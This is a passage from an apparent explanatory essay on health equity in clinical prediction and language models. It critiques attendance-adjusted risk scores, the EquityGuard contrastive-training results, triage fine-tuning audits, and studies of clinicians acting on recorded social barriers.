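> estimated true risk = recorded risk ÷ probability that an ill patient attends

In the earlier example of two groups with different attendance, this gives 20 percent for both the first group (18 ÷ 0.9) and the second (12 ÷ 0.6). That is above the 15 percent threshold, so both groups get the extra care.

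But hospitals rarely know how often ill patients attend. If only 40 percent of the ill patients in the second group attend, the group's recorded risk is 8 percent. If a developer divides that risk by the group's overall attendance of 60 percent, the result is about 13 percent, and the whole group still misses out.

Contrastive training changes how a model represents patients internally. *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses it in EquityGuard, a method meant to stop social details from influencing a model's answers. The models were trained on sets of three versions of the same question. In one example, the question is what to prescribe next for a 40-year-old whose type 2 diabetes remains poorly controlled on metformin. The neutral version gives no social details, the near version adds that the patient is African American,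 and the far version adds that the patient is African American and has a low income.

The model turns each version into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the distances between these lists:

> total loss = task loss + 0.1 × contrastive loss
>
> contrastive loss = max(0, 1 + distance from neutral to near − distance from neutral to far)

Training minimizes the total loss. If the near version is 0.2 from the neutral one and the far version is 0.3 from it, the contrastive loss is 0.9. The model can reduce this loss by moving the near version closer to the neutral one or the far version further away. Moving the far version away teaches the model to treat the low-income patient as more different, which is odd for a method meant to make social details matter less.

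The results for matching patients to clinical trials are correspondingly mixed. The scores below, out of 100, measure the quality of each model's ten highest-ranked trials.

| Detail in the patient description | LLaMA 3, before | LLaMA 3, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 71.1 |
| Low income | 81.3 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 56.7 |
| Unemployed | 83.4 | 87.4 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
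| Homeless | 66.8 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 68.8 |
| Disabled | 79.1 | 59.9 | 50.4 | 56.9 |

LLaMA already did better for low-income patients than for patients with no social details, and the difference grew from 12.5 to 19.5 points. Ji and colleagues nevertheless present LLaMA's higher score for low-income patients as a gain in fairness. Mistral's score for low-income patients fell by almost 17 points. The trial-matching data contained fewer than 200 patient descriptions, so some of these changes may be noise.

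EquityGuard did better in other tests. LLaMA's trial-matching scores for different racial groups ranged from about 68 to 73 without it and were all near 70 with it. On medical exam questions about low-income patients, the error rate fell from 18.4 to 12.7 percent for LLaMA and from 19.8 to 14.2 percent for Mistral.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would be a bad fit for the diabetes question. Some of the drugs that doctors add to metformin are expensive, so a model that gives rich and poor patients identical answers would pass a simple fairness test and still recommend a drug the poorer patient can't afford.

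Fine-tuning a model for a specific task may teach it which details matter. In the audit by Aljohani and colleagues, adding a detail changed 16.02 percent of the model's ratings before it was fine-tuned for triage and 5.27 percent afterward, and the fine-tuned model still reacted to a seizure. But the fine-tuning took about 117,000 cases rated by nurses, so the model may have learned any bias those nurses had.

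### Acting on what the note says

The value of a record of financial hardship, like that of a no-show score, depends on what the clinic does next. The clinic may prescribe a cheaper drug, or it may do nothing.

In the veterans' program, clinicians regularly discussed examples from the recorded visits. After this feedback began, the share of known barriers that their care plans addressed rose from 67 to 72 percent. One patient's medications had twice been stolen from the entrance to their apartment. The clinician had the drugs sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and the patient's HbA1c fell from 9.1 to 7.4 percent in four months.

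When the plan addressed the barrier, 73 percent of the warning signs improved, compared with 46 percent when it did not. This is encouraging, but clinicians may have addressed the barriers that were easiest to fix, since redirecting a delivery is much simpler than changing a warehouse's shifts.

Weiner and colleagues also report that the share of patients admitted to hospital fell from 19.0 to 16.5 percent with the most intensive feedback. They estimate that the program saved $25.2 million and cost $337,242. That saving seems too large because clinicians addressed only about 3 more barriers per 100 visits, which is unlikely to have prevented 2.5 hospital admissions per 100 patients. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in the admission rate was 7 percent, with a plausible range from 2 to 12 percent, so the saving is much less certain than the published range of $23.9 to $26.6 million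 suggests. Even a tenth of the estimated saving, however, would be several times the program's cost.

The randomized trial in Chicago found no benefit to patients. Over the following months, 42.6 percent of the warning signs improved in the group with prompts and 48.5 percent in the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main analysis adjusted for whether the care plan addressed the barrier, which excludes the main way the prompts could have helped. However, the raw figures don't show a benefit either.

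The trial was probably too small to settle the question. The prompts led clinicians to address about 8 more barriers in every 100. Even if addressing a barrier raises the chance of improvement from 46 to 73 percent, the difference seen in the veterans' program, the overall improvement rate would rise by only about 2 percentage points. A study of 452 visits could not reliably detect that. Patients in both groups also filled in the questionnaire, which may have led some in the comparison group to raise their problems even though their clinicians received no prompt.

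A clinic should also make sure it can provide a kind of help before it pays for software to find patients who need it. Weiner and colleagues point out that a clinician can teach someone to use an inhaler in a few minutes, while only some clinics can help with transport. Mr. Ellis needs a cheaper insulin and an appointment outside his shifts. If his clinic can't provide these, he will still run out of insulin at the end of the month, and the software may add "financial hardship" to his record, where it could bias another model against him.
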